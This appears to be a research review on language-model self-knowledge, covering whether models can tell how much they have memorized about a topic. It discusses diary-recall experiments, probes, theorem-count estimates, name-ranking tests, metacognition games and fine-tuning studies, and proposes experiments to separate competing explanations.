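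This shows that a rough measure of what the model knows about a subject exists before it writes a word, as it would if the model stored a total. But the probe predicts the share of questions the model answers correctly, and a model could get a perfect score whether it had read one good document on the subject or a hundred. A correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 also leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and a model would need a precise measure to tell three entries from four. Finally, Gottesman and Geva trained the probe to find this information, so its success does not show that the model uses it.

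Other probes can estimate how much a model is about to write. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted answer length from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, more accurately for larger models within the same family. The models' own estimates of their answer length were much worse. Probes in *LARFT*, a 2026 study of length instructions, could also predict answer length at the first generated word, but only from about the tenth layer on. If a diary model's state after the recall question predicts the length of its answer, the model probably encodes roughly where it will stop before it starts writing. However, length is only a rough measure of the number of entries, because entries vary from one line to eight.

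### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest change to the diary experiment would be to replace the entry numbers with random words and ask for the entries in any order. Dates would not work, because a model could remember the latest date just as it remembers the highest number. Another option is to keep the numbers but leave Nora's second entry out of training, so that her highest number is still 3 but the model has memorized only two entries. The explanations predict different results:

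| Test | Stored total | Familiarity check | Highest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words instead of numbers | Stops correctly | Stops correctly | Stops at random |
| Nora's second entry left out of training | Recites two entries | Stops after Entry 1 or skips to Entry 3 | Goes on to Entry 3, perhaps inventing Entry 2 |
| Model must give the number before reciting, with numbered titles | Correct | No better than guessing | Correct |
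| The same, with random words | Correct | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

Models this small are unlikely to follow an unfamiliar instruction, so asking for the number first would require training them a little on such questions about other diarists. If the entries had no numbers, a correct answer would be strong evidence that the model stores a total. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since Dong and colleagues found that a model's internal state can contain information about its answers that the model fails to report.

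Researchers could train a probe to read the number of entries from the model's internal state at the end of the recall question, before the model has recited anything, and test it on other diarists. A successful probe would not show that the model uses the number, because the vision-language model also had a count that did not determine its next choice. The researchers would therefore also need to change the number in the internal state from three to five, using values that occur naturally for other diarists, and see whether the model tries to recite a fourth and fifth entry.

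The same approach could extend to real topics. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia and labeled the people, places and things mentioned in each passage. Researchers could use these labels to count the passages about a subject that a model saw in training, then compare that count with a probe's estimate. The passages have no entry numbers that could help the probe.

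In the original experiment, the models were trained on thousands of worked examples of stopping in the right place. The results therefore show that models can learn to use information about where a diary ends, but not that they do so without such practice. Prato and colleagues propose adding the documents to the pre-training of a much larger model and then training it to follow instructions, but this would still include practice at recalling every document on a topic. A stricter test would leave that practice out, or limit it to another kind of document, such as recipes, before asking the model to recall the diaries.

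## Can current models tell how much they know about real topics?

Leading models can usually tell a name they know from one they don't, but there is little evidence that they can tell how much they know about a real topic. When researchers asked three of them which of two names they knew more about, the answers matched the names' fame more closely than the models' own record of answering questions about them. Whether newer models are improving depends on what researchers test. Most tests also lack the main advantage of the diaries, which is that the researchers know everything the topic contains.

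### Storing a fact and recalling it

Researchers don't know what a model has stored about a real topic. They can't find out just by questioning the model, because it can fail to recall a fact it has stored.

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check storage, they recreated the kind of text in which a model would have read the fact and had the model fill in the missing part. To check recall, they asked for the fact in different wordings and in both directions, such as from a book to its author and from the author to the book.

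In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts tested, but failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately and 11–12% when they could reason first. The standard was strict, since a model that could answer in only one direction counted as failing. Models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. The paper cautions that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that the results may not hold for other material.

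How much a model knows about a topic can mean at least two things, how much it has stored or how much it can produce. A model that lists eight facts and stops may be right that it can recall no more, even if it has stored ten. The amount it can produce also depends on how long it reasons. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

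### Estimating the number of theorems a model knows

Researchers can try to measure how much a model knows by examining its answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models for 20 mathematical theorems at a time and repeated the request 30,000 times. They kept the names they could find in Wikipedia or two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared.

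They then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they kept asking. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If *n₁* is the number of theorems that appeared exactly once, *n₂* the number that appeared twice and so on, the basic estimate for *t* times as many further answers is

*t* × *n₁* − *t*² × *n₂* + *t*³ × *n₃* − …

Many theorems that appeared only once suggest that many others have not appeared yet. Li and colleagues set *t* to 100, which makes the later terms very large, so they used a version that shrinks each term and stops after six, eight or ten terms. With six terms, their formula begins at roughly 5.8*n₁* − 14.3*n₂* + 19.0*n₃*. The estimate is therefore sensitive to a few rarely seen theorems.

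Li and colleagues write that models typically reveal 20–50% of what they know, but seven of the nine models had named 59–84% of their estimated total of theorems. GPT-4o had named 702 of an estimated 1,189.

The totals are hard to accept as measures of knowledge. The method estimated 1,331 theorems for a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters, but only 201 for the far more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude probably gave less varied answers to the same request. The method estimates how many theorems a model would eventually name in response to one prompt, which may be far fewer than it could discuss if someone else named them.

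Li and colleagues did not ask the models how many theorems they knew, because they considered such answers inconsistent or exaggerated. Their estimate therefore does not measure self-knowledge, though a better version could be used to check models' self-reports.

### Asking models which of two names they know better

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) contains the closest direct test. Its main project, NameRank, measures how widely models recognize a person, tool or other named thing. Li and Shi asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 names. Another model judged whether each answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that the question did not reveal. A name's score is the share of the 36 models whose answers passed.

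Li and Shi gave the self-report test to only three of the 36 models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model 3,350 pairs of names, drawn from 400 real names and 30 invented ones, and asked which name in each pair it knew more specific, verifiable facts about. The model could also answer that it knew both equally well or recognized neither.

Li and Shi turned these choices into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each name a strength *s*. The chance of choosing name A over name B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)), and the method finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. Their version also allows for ties. They compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relationship.

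| Each model's ranking compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall recognition across the 36 models | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| The share of the 36 models that know the name | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| The rankings of the other two models | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| The model's own scores, for names it knows | −0.09 to 0.04 |

The three rankings combined correlated at about 0.83 with overall recognition. Li and Shi conclude that the models' answers reflect how famous a name is, which the models picked up from their training text, rather than what the models know.

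The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Models trained on similar text probably know similar things, so their rankings would agree even if each model reported its own knowledge accurately. The near-zero correlation is stronger evidence, but it depends on how Li and Shi scored each model's knowledge, which was by how well a single answer of about 150 words matched a reference text. A model could know a lot about someone and still score low because the reference text mentioned other facts. Li and Shi warn that these scores do not measure depth of knowledge across different names.

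Comparing only names a model knows also leaves out the easiest distinction, between knowing something and knowing nothing. When models compared a name they knew with one they did not, they chose the known name in 63–74% of cases and the unknown one in 9–14%, and mostly declined to choose in the rest.

Fame could explain much of this too, since models are more likely to know famous names. But in a few pairs, the model knew only the less famous name. A model that judged by fame alone would have chosen the more famous name in these pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the name it knew in 65% of them and the other two models each did so in 36%, while none chose the more famous name in more than 9%. This suggests that the models use some information about their own knowledge, but the evidence comes from only 26, 14 and 69 pairs for the three models.

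The models preferred an invented name to one they knew in only one of 684 pairs. This result is less informative because invented names also lack fame, so the models could have been judging fame rather than how much they knew.

Even a perfect ranking would not show the same thing as the diary result. A model could correctly rank Marie Curie above a minor chemist by how much text about each it was trained on, and still be unable to tell when it has recited everything it has memorized about either.

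### Do newer and larger models do better?

Larger models did better in the diary experiment, but Barkan and colleagues found no such general trend when they asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. All the models overestimated their success. Claude was the only family in which more capable models were both less overconfident and better at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. Most Claude models were still worse at making this distinction than several Llama and GPT models.

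Barkan and colleagues offered language models nine programming jobs in a row, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. On average, the models could do half the jobs. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth job, mainly because they turned down more jobs. They had not become much better at picking the ones they could do.

In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models updated their predictions of success while working on 499 longer software tasks. Only four predicted significantly better after finishing than after their first step, and models that reasoned before answering were no better than the others.

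*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found more encouraging signs with a method that avoids self-reports. Seventeen models played a game in which they could answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate whose record they had seen. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the questions it would get wrong to the teammate. The questions covered science and general facts, in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

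Models might pass on questions just because they look difficult, so Ackerman adjusted for signs of difficulty such as subject and length. After this adjustment, the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had earlier answered correctly never exceeded 0.3. Its choices correlated more strongly with how uncertain it had been between the multiple-choice options, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better, and the trend was statistically significant on three of the four question sets. But only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever scored higher with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

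In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer. A model that can predict what it answered should give a different answer. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Only three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1) had results on both question sets that a simpler strategy, such as choosing at random, could not explain.

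These findings don't directly contradict those of Barkan and colleagues. Ackerman tried to remove the effect of general difficulty, while Barkan and colleagues measured how well models predicted their success, whatever the predictions were based on. Newer models could be getting better at sensing their own uncertainty without yet making better predictions overall. The difference between choices and self-reports is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models' decisions about programming jobs closely matched the probabilities they had stated. Both studies test whether models can tell if they will succeed at a single question or task, not whether they can tell how much they know. Neither study includes models released after 2025.

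Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, along with six smaller ones. They measured how often each model behaved in certain ways in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked it to predict those rates. Eight of their nine tests concern conduct or bias. The ninth, on how well a model does in different academic subjects, is the closest to a question about how much it knows.

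The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means that the predictions were no help:

| Basis of the prediction | Average of all tests | Performance by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Its prediction about AI systems in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
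| Its prediction about AI systems in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models predicted their own behavior no better than they predicted the behavior of AI systems in general. Other models' predictions about themselves were a better guide to a model's behavior than its own predictions. On the four tests suitable for comparing model sizes, the leading models' self-reports were 0.02 better than the smaller models'. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so the leading models could still be modestly better.

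However, the lack of self-knowledge about academic subjects tells us little, because the same subjects tend to be hard for different models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model, so general knowledge about models would cover almost everything a model could know about itself here. The diaries avoid this problem because general knowledge about AI systems doesn't reveal how many entries Nora wrote.

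### Does training help?

Models can learn to judge their own knowledge better. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored them, and moved the model's parameters toward those of the best copies. A copy earned two points if it said it knew the answer and got it right, none if it said it knew and got it wrong, and one if it said it didn't know.

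The effect is clear in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The published figures imply that before training, its output indicated that it knew 58% of the answers it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the share was still 58% for right answers but had fallen to 23% for wrong ones.

Park and colleagues summarize the two shares in a measure called *d′*, which is 0 if a model is equally likely to say "yes" whether its answer is right or wrong. In five models with up to seven billion parameters, training raised *d′* from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95) scored about the same without this training.

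A model could get part of this gain by learning which trivia questions are hard for everybody, a concern Kadavath and colleagues raised in 2022. To rule this out, Park and colleagues taught the smallest model facts about fictional events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on real trivia only. This test comes closest to the diaries because the researchers controlled what the model learned. The model's *d′* on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that it uses its internal state.

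The other published figures cast doubt on this improvement. After training, the model answered 51.09% of the fictional questions correctly, and its statements about its knowledge matched its performance in 48.97% of cases. Saying "no" to every question would have produced a match in 48.91%. Under Park and colleagues' definitions, a match this close to 48.91% and a *d′* of 0.65 can both hold only if the model almost never said "yes", so the improvement may come from a handful of answers.

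Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models got better at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other tests. The training also changed the models' behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

### When a list runs out

Without special training, older models were bad at ending lists. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for 25 answers to each of 95 list questions that had at most 15 correct answers. One prompt began a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have only five. When they ran out of correct answers, small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger models increasingly made up new ones.

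Ivgi and colleagues also asked for lists about people who do not exist. The Pythia models never declined. Made-up answers rose from about 15% of the total in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

These prompts pushed the models to continue, since stopping early meant ignoring the requested number. But models kept making up answers even when Ivgi and colleagues showed them examples of how to abstain. Training models to follow instructions made them more likely to end a list early, but the answers they gave generally included more made-up ones.

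In the diary experiment, by contrast, the larger Pythia models usually stopped at the right entry. They probably learned this from the worked examples and did not already have a general tendency to stop when they had nothing left to recall.

The leading models of 2026 are much better at reporting complete ignorance. When Li and Shi showed them two invented names, in 95–100% of cases they answered that they recognized neither. But the test offered "neither" as an option, and rejecting an unknown name is easier for a model than noticing that it has listed everything it knows about a familiar one.

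### Why a model can stop correctly and still misjudge its knowledge

Prato and colleagues trained the diary models on thousands of examples of one narrow behavior and could score it exactly. In most of the other tests, models had to answer unfamiliar questions about broad knowledge or abilities, and the researchers had only rough measures to compare the answers with. A model could therefore do well on the diary test and badly on the others, even if it had the same kind of information about its memory in both cases.

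The two tasks may also require different information. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report something it computes while answering a single prompt, but not how it behaves across many prompts, because no single computation contains that information. After Nora's third entry, a model only has to determine whether there is a fourth. To say how much it knows about Marie Curie, it would have to sum up what it could answer to many different questions.

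The probes on names found that some models contain a rough summary of how much they know, but a model that hasn't been trained to report this summary may be unable to put it into words.
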